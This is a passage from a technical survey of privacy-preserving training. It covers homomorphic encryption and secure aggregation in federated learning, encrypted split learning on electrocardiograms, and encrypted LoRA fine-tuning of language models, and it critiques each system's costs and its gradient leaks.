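In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (2017), Phong, Aono and colleagues pointed out such a leak in a 2015 system by Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov and fixed it by encrypting the gradients. The clients share a secret key that the server does not have. The server stores the network's weights in encrypted form and adds each client's encrypted gradient to them. Every client can download the result and decrypt it.

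Encrypted addition gives the same totals as ordinary addition, so the network is as accurate as one trained on the combined data without encryption. Phong and colleagues call the extra work tolerable.

Because the clients share a private key, one dishonest client is enough to expose all the others' gradients to the server. If the two clients in the toy example send 2,020 and 2,385, the server can read neither. But if its operator persuades the second client to decrypt 2,020, the operator learns that the first client's gradient is 3. The operator could also enrol a client of its own to obtain the key. With only two clients, each can find the other's gradient without the server's help by subtracting its own from the total.

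### BatchCrypt: a hundred gradients in one ciphertext

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *BatchCrypt*, measured how much time Paillier encryption adds to training in FATE, software that the Chinese bank WeBank developed for federated learning between companies. They placed nine clients in data centres in Tokyo, Hong Kong, London, Virginia and Oregon. In each round, a client spent about 60% of its time encrypting gradients, 20% decrypting the total, and most of the rest transferring data and waiting. Computing the gradients took less than 0.5%.

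Paillier's scheme is slow because it raises very long numbers to very large powers. With a 2,048-bit key, encrypting 900,000 numbers took 19 minutes on a 16-thread machine. Each ciphertext is a number modulo n², so it takes up 4,096 bits, 128 times as many as a typical 32-bit gradient. This and other overhead multiplied the traffic by more than 150. WeBank said that encrypted gradients were impractical for most of its applications, so those applications were limited to partners that trusted each other or to departments of one company.

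A Paillier message can be almost as long as the modulus n, and a single gradient fills only a small part of it. BatchCrypt rounds each gradient to 16 bits and writes 100 of them side by side in one number. In decimal digits, a client with the gradients 0.12 and 0.35 could encrypt 012035, and a client with 0.40 and 0.08 could encrypt 040008. The sum is 052043, which the clients read as 0.52 and 0.43.

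A minus sign cannot apply to just one part of a long number, so BatchCrypt stores negative gradients the way processors store negative numbers. With three decimal digits, −7 becomes 993. Adding 9 gives 1,002, and dropping the leading 1 leaves 2, which is −7 + 9. Blank digits between neighbouring gradients hold the leading 1 so that it does not change the next gradient. The nine clients also cap unusually large gradients and leave enough digits for the sum of all their gradients. To choose the cap, the server needs the range of the gradients in each layer, which the clients send unencrypted.

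Packing made a round of training 23 to 93 times faster and cut traffic by a factor of 66 to 101, with the largest gains for the largest network. Training until the networks stopped improving would have taken too long to run in full, so Zhang and colleagues projected the totals from measured rounds and simulations:

| Network | Weights | Paillier, one gradient per ciphertext | BatchCrypt | No encryption |
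|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, pictures of clothing | 102,000 | 123 hours | 8.9 hours | 3.2 hours |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.25 million | 9,496 hours | 131 hours | 34 hours |
| Text generator, Shakespeare | 4.02 million | 8,484 hours | 105 hours | 12 hours |

For the text generator, the cost of cloud machines and traffic would have fallen from about $75,000 to $930. Rounding to 16 bits did little harm to accuracy. AlexNet reached 74.04%, compared with 73.97% without rounding, but rounding to 8 bits lowered its accuracy to 71.47%.

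BatchCrypt still uses a shared key, which one randomly chosen client generates and sends to the rest. Four million weights is also few compared with the billions in language models.

### Encrypting only part of the update

Companies that tune a language model together can exchange less data by using LoRA, because they only have to share the small matrices it adds. The SHE-LoRA system of Liu and colleagues encrypts only a fraction of these matrices, and it uses CKKS instead of Paillier.

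LoRA changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Averaging B and A separately across clients gives the wrong result. If one client has B = 1 and A = 2 and another has B = 3 and A = 4, the products are 2 and 12, which average 7, but the average B times the average A is 6. The server therefore has to multiply before it averages. SHE-LoRA leaves B unencrypted and encrypts some columns of A, so the server multiplies encrypted numbers only by unencrypted ones.

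Each client ranks the columns by the size of their weights and of the inputs that reach them, assuming that the columns with the most influence on the model also reveal the most. If each client encrypted its own top-ranked columns, the sum would be encrypted in every column that any client had chosen, which would increase the amount of ciphertext. The clients therefore send their rankings to the server in a form that shows only the order, and the server proposes a common set of columns to encrypt. Less powerful devices encrypt fewer of these columns.

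In a test of SHE-LoRA with 50 clients and OpenLLaMA-3B, each client encrypted between 0.125% and 0.5% of the parameters. This took less than one second per client per round, compared with 311 to 653 seconds for encrypting everything, and reduced traffic by 99.7%. DAGER recovered nothing at these settings. With only 0.03% encrypted, DAGER's score on updates of four sentences was still below 1, compared with 95 without protection. MaskCrypt, an earlier method of partial encryption, left the score at 89 with the same amount of ciphertext.

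#### What the readable part can reveal

Full encryption protects an update against any attack that does not break the scheme, but partial encryption works only if the designer correctly guesses which numbers an attacker needs, and these vary by attack. *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared several selection rules on updates computed from a single example, the easiest case for an attacker. Encrypting the gradients of the largest weights stopped the DAGER attack on GPT-2 with just 0.2% of the update encrypted, but the same rule failed against LAMP, a guess-and-adjust attack, at every level tested.

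Choosing what to encrypt by intuition is also unreliable. The DAGER attack uses the gradients of GPT-2's attention layers, so encrypting all of those layers, 23% of the update, makes it impossible. The LAMP attack still recovered much of the text, with a score of 71 out of 100. The best general rule was to encrypt the largest gradients. To reach the protection that Gu and colleagues wanted, 10% of the update had to be encrypted for GPT-2 and 40% for BERT. They tested only five to ten sentences per case, and results varied widely between them.

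This makes SHE-LoRA's near-zero score less reassuring. Its reconstruction tests used DAGER, the attack that is easiest to stop with very little encryption, and its ranking depends partly on the size of the weights. SHE-LoRA might resist LAMP better than the simpler rule did, because it also considers the inputs and its clients send much smaller matrices. But it encrypts only a fraction of a percent, far below 10%, so a hospital would have reason to encrypt more. Liu and colleagues also have all clients share one private key, and they suggest multi-party encryption as a remedy.

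### Masks instead of encryption

Secure aggregation, which Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google developed in 2016 and 2017, hides each update behind random numbers that cancel in the total. Every pair of clients agrees on a mask, which one adds and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have the updates 3, 5 and 2 and work modulo 100. The masks are 41 for A and B, 17 for A and C, and 68 for B and C:

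| Client | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | + 41 + 17 | 61 |
| B | 5 | − 41 + 68 | 32 |
| C | 2 | − 17 − 68 | 17 |

The server adds 61, 32 and 17 and gets 110, or 10 modulo 100, the sum of the three updates.

If C loses its connection, the masks it shared with A and B no longer cancel. The clients therefore use Shamir's secret sharing to distribute pieces of their mask secrets in advance, so that the server can reconstruct the missing masks if enough of the remaining clients help. C's message might still arrive after the server has learned those masks. To keep such a message unreadable, each client also adds a mask of its own, which the others help remove only if the client has not dropped out.

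Masks take far less computation than Paillier encryption, because each client only generates random numbers and adds them. In a system described in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (2026), the server removes a client's masks in 0.0014 seconds. However, each pair of clients must exchange keys, and 1,000 clients form nearly half a million pairs. *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) finds that these exchanges make bandwidth the limit for Google's protocol, while the limit for Paillier is processor time, an extrapolated 420 seconds per round for 1,000 clients. According to *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), some later protocols reduce the exchanges by having each client share masks with only a few neighbours, and one called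 Flamingo does so by deriving the masks for every round from long-term keys.

Masks also protect updates against collusion better than a shared key does. If C tells the server its masks, the two can work out that A's and B's updates add up to 8, but not the individual updates.

HE is still the better choice when the server must not see the total. With masks, the server learns the sum in every round and can follow the model as it develops. Zhang and colleagues consider this unacceptable for banks that rent a server from a cloud company and want to keep the model to themselves. With HE, clients also don't have to agree on new masks each round, and nothing has to be repaired when one drops out. These advantages matter most to a few organisations with fast connections, while masks are more practical for thousands of phones.

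Even organisations that want HE may not need Paillier's scheme. *FLASHE* (2021) presents an additive scheme that encrypts and decrypts with the same secret key, lengthens training in FATE by at most 6% and adds no traffic. Masks can only produce sums, but with LoRA the server needs the products of the matrices B and A. *SecLoRA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with functional encryption, in which a key reveals the result of one particular computation and nothing else.

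Sometimes even the clients are not allowed to have the finished model, for example because regulations restrict a model trained on medical records. *HE-OFT* handles this case with CKKS and a split secret key, as in POSEIDON. Each client tunes a public model on its own data and uploads the encrypted change in its final layer once. The server combines these changes into a shared final layer that nobody decrypts. To classify a text or image, a client runs the rest of the model itself and encrypts the result. The server then applies the shared layer and picks the most likely class, and only the client that asked can read the answer.

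On five tasks, the shared layer's accuracy was 61% to 79%, compared with 20% to 48% for a client that trained alone. A colluding client can no longer expose the others, but in the version tested, nobody can make queries if one client goes offline. Keeping the model hidden also slows every query, and a single answer takes 56 to 255 seconds with a GPU.

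## Split learning with encrypted activations

Split learning, which Otkrist Gupta and Ramesh Raskar introduced in 2018, gives the client only the first few layers of the network, whereas in federated learning each client trains a complete copy. The client runs its data through its layers and sends the resulting activations to a server, which runs the remaining layers. During training, the server works backwards from the error to correct its own weights and sends the client the gradient of the error with respect to the activations, which the client uses to correct the first layers.

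In the basic form, the server computes the error, so it needs the labels (the correct answers). *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020) also describes a U-shaped form, in which the computation goes from the client to the server and back. The client then computes the error and keeps both the data and the labels.

Splitting a network does not change its arithmetic, so it need not lower accuracy. But the server can read the activations, which may reveal the data.

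### Heartbeats in the activations

*Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models* (Abuadbba, Kim et al., 2020) tested split learning on electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The network sorts heartbeats into five types, one normal and four abnormal. The study used 26,490 heartbeats from the public MIT-BIH collection, half for training and half for testing. The network reached 98.9% accuracy with or without the split.

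The client ran two convolution layers, which turned each heartbeat into 16 channels. When the researchers plotted these channels as curves, some looked much like the original heartbeat. A convolution combines a few neighbouring measurements at a time and keeps them in order, so the shape of the signal can easily survive. The researchers also calculated distance correlation, which measures dependence on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1, and found a value of 0.89 for the most revealing channel.

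Giving the client more layers helped only a little. With eight convolution layers, the highest correlation was still 0.69, and the client had to do much more of the work that split learning is supposed to move to the server. The researchers also tried differential privacy, adding random noise to the activations before the client sent them. At the strongest setting, ε = 1, the noise hid the heartbeats in every channel, but accuracy fell from 98.9% to 50%.

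### One training step of Split Ways

Encryption can hide the activations without drowning them in noise. Khan, Nguyen and Michalas (2023), in *Split Ways*, combined CKKS with a U-shaped network for the same heartbeats. They simplified the network to two convolution layers on the client and one linear layer on the server. It trains on batches of four heartbeats, and each batch goes through these steps:

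1. The client runs the four heartbeats through its convolution layers. Each heartbeat starts as 128 measurements and ends as 256 activations, in 8 channels of 32. The client encrypts the activations and sends them.
2. The server multiplies the encrypted activations by its readable weights and adds its constants. This gives five encrypted scores per heartbeat, one for each type, which the server returns.
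3. The client decrypts the scores, applies softmax and compares the result with the labels. It then computes two gradients, one for the scores and one for the server's weights.
4. The client sends both gradients to the server, which corrects its weights and constants. The server also computes the gradient of the activations and sends it back, and the client uses it to correct the convolution layers.

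The server multiplies ciphertexts only by unencrypted numbers, and only once in each step, so it doesn't need bootstrapping or a polynomial in place of an activation function.

Khan and colleagues trained the network for ten epochs, or passes through the training data, with each of five sets of encryption parameters:

| Ring degree | Modulus | Scale Δ | Time per epoch | Traffic per epoch | Accuracy |
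|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split or encryption | – | – | 4.8 s | none | 88.06% |
| Split, no encryption | – | – | 8.6 s | 33 MB | 88.06% |
| 8,192 | 200 bits | 2⁴⁰ | 14.0 hours | 37.8 TB | 85.31% |
| 8,192 | 122 bits | 2²¹ | 13.6 hours | 22.4 TB | 80.63% |
| 4,096 | 80 bits | 2²¹ | 4.2 hours | 4.5 TB | 85.41% |
| 4,096 | 100 bits | 2²⁰ | 5.0 hours | 4.6 TB | 80.78% |
| 2,048 | 54 bits | 2¹⁶ | 1.4 hours | 0.6 TB | 22.65% |

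(The paper gives traffic in "Mb" and "Tb", but the unencrypted figure only fits the size of the activations if these mean megabytes and terabytes.)

The best encrypted version lost 2.65 percentage points of accuracy, but it took about 1,700 times as long as the unencrypted split version and sent over 100,000 times as much data. The client and server ran on the same machine, so the running times don't reflect the time needed to send this data over a network. At 100 megabits per second, transferring the 4.5 TB sent in each epoch would take about four days.

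With the smallest parameters, the network learned nothing useful. Each of the four most common heartbeat types makes up 22.65% of the test set, so the network almost certainly gave the same answer every time. The other results do not improve steadily with larger parameters, which suggests that chance played a part. Encryption may not explain all of the lost accuracy, because the server used plain gradient descent in the encrypted version and Adam, a more sophisticated method, in the unencrypted one.

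#### More activations and longer recordings

In *A More Secure Split* (2023), Khan, Nguyen and Michalas doubled the number of activations to 512. This raised accuracy to 92.84% without encryption, but the best encrypted version reached only 84.69%, which was no better than the smaller network.

They also tried putting the same activation from all four heartbeats into one ciphertext, much as CryptoNets does with pixels. This made training 23% to 35% faster and cut traffic by a factor of up to 13, although a batch of four heartbeats fills only four of the 2,048 slots that a ring of degree 4,096 provides. Accuracy changed erratically, rising from 22.65% to 70.12% with the smallest parameters but falling from 85.41% to 79.00% with the best setting from the table.

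The group ran a further test, also published that year in *Love or Hate?*, on PTB-XL, a collection of 21,837 ten-second electrocardiograms with 12 channels each. Each recording produced 2,000 activations. Accuracy was 67.68% without encryption. The best encrypted setting reached 65.42% but took 20 hours and 116 TB of traffic per epoch, while the smallest encryption parameters gave 65.33% with 2.1 hours and 1.9 TB per epoch. Khan and colleagues warn that the loss in accuracy may be small only because the network was weak to begin with.

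### Recovering the activations from the gradients

The client encrypts the activations, but the server can read both gradients that the client sends back. Khan and colleagues acknowledge in *Split Ways* that this leaks the activations. They accept the leak because leaving the gradients unencrypted keeps the server's weights readable and the multiplicative depth low. They still state in the abstract that the method preserves the privacy of the raw training data.

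Let A be the activations, with one row of 256 numbers per heartbeat, and let G be the gradient of the scores, with one row of five numbers per heartbeat. The gradient of the server's weights is then AᵀG, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The server receives G and AᵀG, so how serious the leak is depends on how much of A it can recover from them.

A smaller case with two heartbeats, two activations and three types shows how. Suppose the first heartbeat has the activations 3 and 1, and the second has 2 and 5. The network gives the first heartbeat the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and it belongs to the first type. It gives the second 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and that one belongs to the third type. To get each row of G, the client subtracts 1 from the probability of the correct type:

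| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, first heartbeat | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| G, second heartbeat | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| AᵀG, first activation | −1.1 | 2.1 | −1.0 |

The last row is 3 times the first plus 2 times the second. The server doesn't know the 3 and the 2, so it calls them x and y and solves

−0.5x + 0.2y = −1.1

0.3x + 0.6y = 2.1.

The only solution is x = 3 and y = 2, which are the first activations of the two heartbeats. The row for the second activation gives 1 and 5 in the same way. The third column is redundant because every row of G sums to zero.

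With five types, each row of G therefore provides at most four independent numbers. In a batch of four heartbeats, the server has four unknowns for each activation, and the four rows of G are generally independent. It can then compute all the activations at once:

Aᵀ = (AᵀG) · Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹.

This requires no attack on CKKS and only a few thousand ordinary multiplications. It works less well when two heartbeats of the same type receive nearly identical probabilities, because their rows are almost the same and small rounding errors matter more. But every heartbeat appears in all ten epochs, so the server can try several times.

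The server can also read the labels directly from G, because the only negative number in each row is in the position of the correct type, as the table shows. *Split Ways* therefore protects neither the activations nor the labels from the server, although the U-shaped design is supposed to keep the labels with the client.

The security proof in *A More Secure Split* covers only an outsider who intercepts or alters messages and colludes with neither party. It does not address the server, the party that homomorphic encryption is supposed to keep from reading the data. The client encrypts the gradients for transmission, and the server decrypts them on arrival.

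#### A partial repair

Nguyen, Khan and Michalas (2023), in *Split Without a Leak*, confirm that the gradients were readable and demonstrate a similar attack. They suggest that the server could ask for batches of five, to make G square and invert it. Strictly, the square matrix has no inverse, because its rows sum to zero, so their calculation probably worked only because of rounding. The server doesn't need to change the batch size, since the original batches of four are already small enough. Several channels of the activations they recovered clearly resembled the client's heartbeats.

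In the new protocol, the client sends G but not AᵀG. The server computes AᵀG itself from the encrypted activations, so the result is encrypted, and the weights become encrypted when the server updates them. To remove the noise that builds up, the server masks the encrypted weights with a number and sends them to the client. The client decrypts them and sends them back, and the server removes the mask.

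This probably doesn't close the leak. The server again has readable weights and also knows their values before the correction. The difference is AᵀG multiplied by the learning rate, a constant both parties know. If the client returns the weights after every batch, as the published algorithm appears to require, the server can recover the activations as before. The client also appears to send G without encryption, which would still reveal the labels.

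Larger batches would make the activations harder to recover. With 64 heartbeats, the server would have only four independent equations for 64 unknowns. Larger batches also save time, but they lowered accuracy:

| Heartbeats per batch | Time per epoch | Traffic per epoch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 hours | 240 GB | 83.49% |
| 16 | 48 minutes | 63 GB | 74.77% |
| 64 | 16 minutes | 18 GB | 62.08% |

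Nguyen and colleagues report that their protocol is six times faster than *Split Ways* and needs about 160 times less traffic, but they compare it with the slowest setting of *Split Ways*. Compared with the most accurate setting, it is less than twice as fast and needs about 19 times less traffic. On PTB-XL, it was slower than *Split Ways*, taking 28 hours per epoch, and its accuracy was only 58.71%.

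### CURE: encrypting the server's layers

*CURE* (Kanpak, Shabbir and colleagues, 2024) swaps which layers the client and server run. The server stores the data and runs the first layers, while the client keeps the labels and runs the last ones. The server's weights stay encrypted under the client's key throughout training.

For each batch, the server computes its layers under encryption and sends the result to the client. The client decrypts it, runs the remaining layers, computes the error and updates its weights. It then encrypts the gradient of the server's output and sends it back. The server uses the encrypted gradient to update its own weights without decrypting anything. The server never sees an unencrypted gradient, so it cannot recover activations or labels as it could in *Split Ways*. Kanpak and colleagues prove this for an honest-but-curious server.

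The client can encrypt the data as well as the labels, or leave the data readable to save computation, in which case CURE protects only the labels. Kanpak and colleagues give the example of genomes stored without encryption, where the client wants to hide who has been diagnosed with autism. But a genome can identify a person and reveal other health risks, so a hospital would often have reason to encrypt it.

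CURE can put several layers on the server, using a degree-3 polynomial in place of ReLU. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in all four networks tested, for example from 98.95% to 98.76% for LeNet, a network for handwritten digits. These figures come from unencrypted training with simulated encryption noise. The researchers checked the simulation against three epochs of encrypted training.

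The encrypted layers are still slow. Training LeNet on a single image took 0.2 seconds on 40 processor cores with one layer on the server and 3.2 seconds with all nine. Most of the tests used a ring of degree 8,192, which allows only a few levels and is too small for ordinary CKKS bootstrapping. Deeper encrypted networks would need a larger ring. At degree 65,536, with five layers on the server, Kanpak and colleagues report 35,496 seconds (almost ten hours) for one image.

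On PTB-XL, CURE took 5.3 hours per epoch on six cores with one layer on the server, while Khan and colleagues' system took 20 hours. The 20 hours is for their slowest PTB-XL setting, although that setting uses the same ring degree as CURE. The headline claim that CURE is up to 210 times faster than earlier encrypted training is harder to accept. It is based on 3.17 hours per epoch on MNIST, but the paper also reports 1.476 seconds per image for the same network and number of cores. At that rate, the 60,000 training images would take almost 25 hours, unless the server processed several at once.

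#### Later alternatives

Some later systems avoid homomorphic encryption. In *Split Happens* (2025), the client adds a random mask to its activations and sends them to two servers. The servers use function secret sharing, which splits a function such as ReLU into two keys, so that each server computes only a share of the result. This takes less computation, but the client has to trust the two servers not to collude. *TL++* (2026) also uses secret sharing, and argues that CURE's encryption still takes too much computation for deep networks that need many rounds of training. *SplitML*, which combines split and federated learning, keeps fully homomorphic encryption and adds differential privacy.

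*Split Ways* encrypted activations with an established scheme, but its protocol also sent other values in readable form, and the server could recover the activations. The security of the encryption is therefore weak evidence that such a protocol is private. Surveys of the field nonetheless tend to treat speed as the main remaining problem. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025) rates homomorphic encryption high on privacy and lists its heavy overhead as the limitation. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) takes the security of established encryption schemes as given and looks for ways to use them more efficiently.

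### How much work the server takes over

In *Split Ways*, the server holds 1,285 of the network's 2,061 weights and constants but does only about 2% of the multiplications needed for a prediction. Its linear layer uses each weight once per heartbeat, which takes 1,280 multiplications. The client's two convolutional layers reuse their weights at every position in the signal, which takes about 55,000 multiplications per heartbeat.

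During training, the client also has to compute the gradient of the server's weights, which takes another 1,280 multiplications per heartbeat. Encrypting the activations takes the client far more work than the server saves it. Without encryption or a split, the client's machine could train the whole network in 48 seconds.

The server's model isn't secret from the client either, because the client has the activations it sent, the scores it received and every correction to the server's weights. After 257 sufficiently different heartbeats, it can solve for the 256 weights and the constant for each heartbeat type. Nguyen and colleagues concede that leaving only one layer on the server defeats the purpose of split learning, and blame the limits of encrypted computation.

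CURE can move more of the work, but the client doesn't always benefit. Kanpak and colleagues measured this on a MacBook Air, apparently without counting the server's computation:

| Layers on the server | Client's time, LeNet | Client's time, PTB-XL network |
|---|---|---|
| None, no encryption | 23.0 s | 22.0 s |
| 2 | 37.1 s | 46.3 s |
| 3 | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| 5 | 8.0 s | 5.6 s |

With only two layers on the server, the client spent longer encrypting and decrypting than it would have spent training the whole network. With all five layers of the PTB-XL network on the server, the client saved about 16 seconds, but a 40-core server needed 2.6 hours per epoch. CURE therefore makes more sense for a client that cannot store the training data than for one that merely has a slow processor.

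## Fine-tuning language models on encrypted text

Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a task by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a hospital's reports or a company's emails. If the examples are confidential and their owner lacks the hardware for training, a server has to train the model on text it cannot read. There is only one data owner, unlike in federated learning, and that owner wants the server to do as much of the work as possible.

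### Why training takes more work than inference

Suppose a model has a single weight, 2, and receives the input 3, for which the right answer is 7. It outputs 6, so the error is −1. The gradient is the error times the input, or −3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 2 + 0.3 = 2.3. If the input and the answer are encrypted, the server computes the gradient by multiplying two ciphertexts, and the new weight is also a ciphertext. From the next step on, the server must multiply encrypted inputs by encrypted weights, which takes several times as long as multiplying them by unencrypted weights.

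In a deeper network, the server also has to propagate the error back through every layer. This backward pass roughly doubles the multiplicative depth, according to *PrivFT* (2019). It multiplies by the transpose of each weight matrix, and transposing a matrix under encryption takes rotations. Each update also uses up levels of the encrypted weights, so the server has to keep bootstrapping them.

Training repeats these computations thousands of times. According to *Glyph* (2019), a small digit classifier needs 50 epochs of 1,000 batches to reach 97.8% accuracy. The values also change as the network learns. In *HETAL* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023), the largest input to softmax grew from 0.38 to over 100 during training on MNIST, so a polynomial fitted to the starting values would soon become inaccurate.

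### Digit classifiers trained under encryption

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Training on Encrypted Data* (2019), Nandakumar, Ratha and colleagues made what they believed was the first attempt to train a deep network under FHE without the client's help. They encrypted every number bit by bit, with 8 bits for inputs and 16 for weights. Each ciphertext held the same bit of the same pixel from 1,800 images. To compute the sigmoid, the server used the encrypted input bits to look up the result in an unencrypted table. To reduce the computation, they shrank the MNIST digits to 8 by 8 pixels, which cut the network from 104,938 weights to 2,778, and accepted about 80-bit security.

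*Neural Network Training on Encrypted Data with TFHE* (2024) gives this system's speed as 0.4 gradients per second per processor thread, counting one gradient for each weight and image. At that rate, 48 threads would take about 2.4 hours to process a batch of 60 images, and more than 13 years to process 50,000 such batches. Nandakumar and colleagues report 96% accuracy, but they almost certainly measured it by running the same low-precision arithmetic without encryption.

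Encrypted training has become much faster since then. Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, trained a network of about 6,800 weights on 14-by-14-pixel images of digits. Ten passes over 4,800 images took 2,967 seconds on a consumer GPU, or about three seconds per update, compared with almost 41 hours on a 12-thread processor. The network reached 90.35% accuracy with encrypted training and 90.41% without encryption. Both scores are low mainly because the training set is small. Similar networks reach about 95% without encryption when trained on all 60,000 images with more passes.

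HETAL avoids most of the work by training only the last layer. The client runs a public pretrained model on its own machine, encrypts the outputs and the labels, and sends them to the server, which trains a new final layer on them. Training took 567 to 3,442 seconds on five datasets and reduced accuracy by at most half a percentage point. After each epoch, the client decrypts the model's scores on some test examples and tells the server when to stop. The client then receives and decrypts the new layer.

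This works well for classifying texts or images. But the client has to run the whole pretrained model itself, and the layers that process the text never adapt to the client's data.

### Why LoRA suits encryption

LoRA adapts the inner layers too, but trains only its thin matrices B and A, often called adapters. With a frozen weight matrix W, the layer computes

Wx + B(Ax).

Suppose W has the rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0), and the input x is (3, 1, 2). Then Wx is (5, 3, 7). Let A be the single row (1, 0, 2) and B the single column (0.1, 0, −0.1). The server computes Ax, which is 7, then multiplies B by 7 to get (0.7, 0, −0.7). Adding this to Wx gives the layer's output, (5.7, 3, 6.3).

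Training on encrypted text turns A and B into ciphertexts, but the server can still read W. In this example, six multiplications involve two encrypted numbers, compared with nine if training changed all of W. For a 768 by 768 matrix in a real model, with adapters of width 2, the number falls from 589,824 to 3,072.

*Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture*, by Donghwan Rho and colleagues, reports timings for a two-layer BERT-style model. Multiplying encrypted activations for 128 tokens by a 768 by 768 matrix took 0.28 seconds when the matrix was unencrypted and 1.26 seconds when it was encrypted. LoRA cut a complete training step on one text from 424 seconds to 77.

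Most of that saving came from the optimiser, which turns gradients into new weights. Rho and colleagues used a variant of Adam, which divides each correction by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. Under encryption, this requires a high-degree polynomial and bootstrapping for every ciphertext of weights. LoRA cut the number of those ciphertexts from 368 to 15 and the optimiser's time from 253 seconds to 10.

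LoRA still requires a backward pass. To update the adapters in an early layer, the server has to propagate the error back through all the later layers, including their frozen weights.

### Zama's protocol: adapters on the client's machine

Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025), in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, keep the adapters with the data owner. The team works at Zama and tested the protocol on Llama-3.2-1B, a public model with about a billion weights. For each frozen matrix, the client and a remote worker do the following:

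1. The client rounds its activations to 8-bit whole numbers, encrypts them and sends them.
2. The worker multiplies them by W and returns the encrypted result.
3. The client decrypts Wx and adds B(Ax), which it computes from its own adapters. It also does the attention step and applies any nonlinear function before encrypting the input for the next matrix.

In the backward pass, the client sends encrypted gradients and the worker multiplies them by the same frozen weights. The client then updates the adapters with any optimiser. The worker never multiplies two ciphertexts, bootstraps or approximates a function. It also never updates its weights, so it does not need the unencrypted gradients that exposed the data in *Split Ways*.

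Like Cheetah, the protocol computes dot products by multiplying polynomials. The worker then gathers up to 2,048 results into one ciphertext and reduces the ciphertext's modulus from 39 bits to 26 before sending it. Noise can corrupt the lower bits of a result, but the top 12 bits remain reliable. This is enough because the client rounds its next input to 8 bits.

#### Does the model still learn?

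Frery and colleagues first tested the rounding without encryption, in runs of 2,500 steps on mathematical word problems. When they fixed one range in advance for all the activations entering a matrix, 8-bit training became unstable, and perplexity ended at 33.4. They then let the client choose a new range for every token and gave each output of a weight matrix its own range. Perplexity fell to 1.239, compared with 1.238 without rounding. A server working alone could not choose a new range for every token, because it cannot read the activations.

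The comparison of encrypted and unencrypted training covered only five steps, during which the two loss curves nearly coincided. The evidence for longer runs is therefore indirect, though the two versions differ only in the small errors that encryption adds.

#### Time, traffic and the client's share

One training step on a single sequence of 16 tokens, or about a dozen words, took 57 minutes and 38 seconds on a laptop GPU. At that speed, 2,500 steps would take 100 days. With sequences of 512 tokens, they would take almost nine years. Different workers can process different tokens, so a thousand such GPUs could in principle finish the 512-token training in a little over three days.

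More workers would not reduce the traffic. Frery and colleagues estimate 267 kB per matrix for 16 tokens, but they count only half of each returned ciphertext. The sizes given elsewhere in their paper imply 373 kB. The model's widest matrices need several ciphertexts per token, so a complete step on 16 tokens transfers roughly 140 MB. Training for 2,500 steps of 512 tokens would transfer about 11 TB, which would take ten days at 100 megabits per second.

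The client has little arithmetic to do. Frery and colleagues estimate 86.5 million operations per step, but they count the adapter operations for one token instead of 16. Correcting this gives about 630 million, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a second. Neither figure includes encryption and decryption, which could easily take the client longer than the rest of its work.

### Leaving everything to the server

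In the design of Rho and colleagues, the client encrypts its text as it would for inference and sends it to the server with the encrypted labels. Because the server then does all the training, the client can go offline, but the server also has to compute attention under encryption.

#### A kernel in place of softmax

Rho and colleagues replace softmax with a Gaussian kernel, which scores a query q against a key k by the distance between them:

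exp(−‖q − k‖² / (2√n)).

‖q − k‖² is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries, and n is the length of the query. If the query is (1, 2) and the keys are (1, 1) and (3, 2), the squared distances are 1 and 4, and the weights are 0.70 and 0.24.

The kernel's weights don't have to add up to 1, so the server does not divide by their sum. It also doesn't need an estimate of the largest score, because the exponent is never positive, which keeps every weight between 0 and 1. In the paper's test, the kernel took 1.44 seconds and softmax took 8.99. A whole training step sped up less, from 77 seconds to 61, because the backward pass spends little time on softmax.

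The drawback is that a model trained with softmax needs further training before it works with the kernel. The provider can do this once, on unencrypted public text.

#### What the encrypted model learned

On eight RTX 4090 graphics cards, one pass over a set of sentence pairs that might be paraphrases took 7.1 hours. One pass over a larger set of questions and possible answers took 202 hours.

Rho and colleagues averaged 70.7 on six language tasks when they trained all the weights of a softmax model without encryption. The average was 67.7 with LoRA and the kernel, and 66.2 when they also trained under encryption. They call the loss minimal, but accuracy in judging whether film reviews are positive fell from 89.9% to 81.9%. Part of the gap may be due to chance, since each unencrypted score is the best of ten runs.

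Rho and colleagues also chose the learning rate and other settings for each task by first training on unencrypted data. The learning rates differed by a factor of 125 between tasks. A provider that cannot read the data could not run such trials, and would have to guess the settings from similar public data or repeat the encrypted training. The client could help by periodically decrypting test scores, as in HETAL.

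#### FELID: packing a batch together

*FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the overall method but changes how the server carries it out. Rho and colleagues encrypt each text separately and store its numbers row by row, so the server must rotate a ciphertext to sum each row. FELID interleaves the texts of a batch and stores their numbers by column.

Suppose three texts have one token each, represented by (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6). One ciphertext holds the first number of each, (1, 3, 5), and another holds the second, (2, 4, 6). For a neuron with weights 10 and 1, the server multiplies the first ciphertext by 10 and adds the second, which gives (12, 34, 56). This computes the neuron's weighted sum for all three texts without a rotation, much as CryptoNets does for thousands of images.

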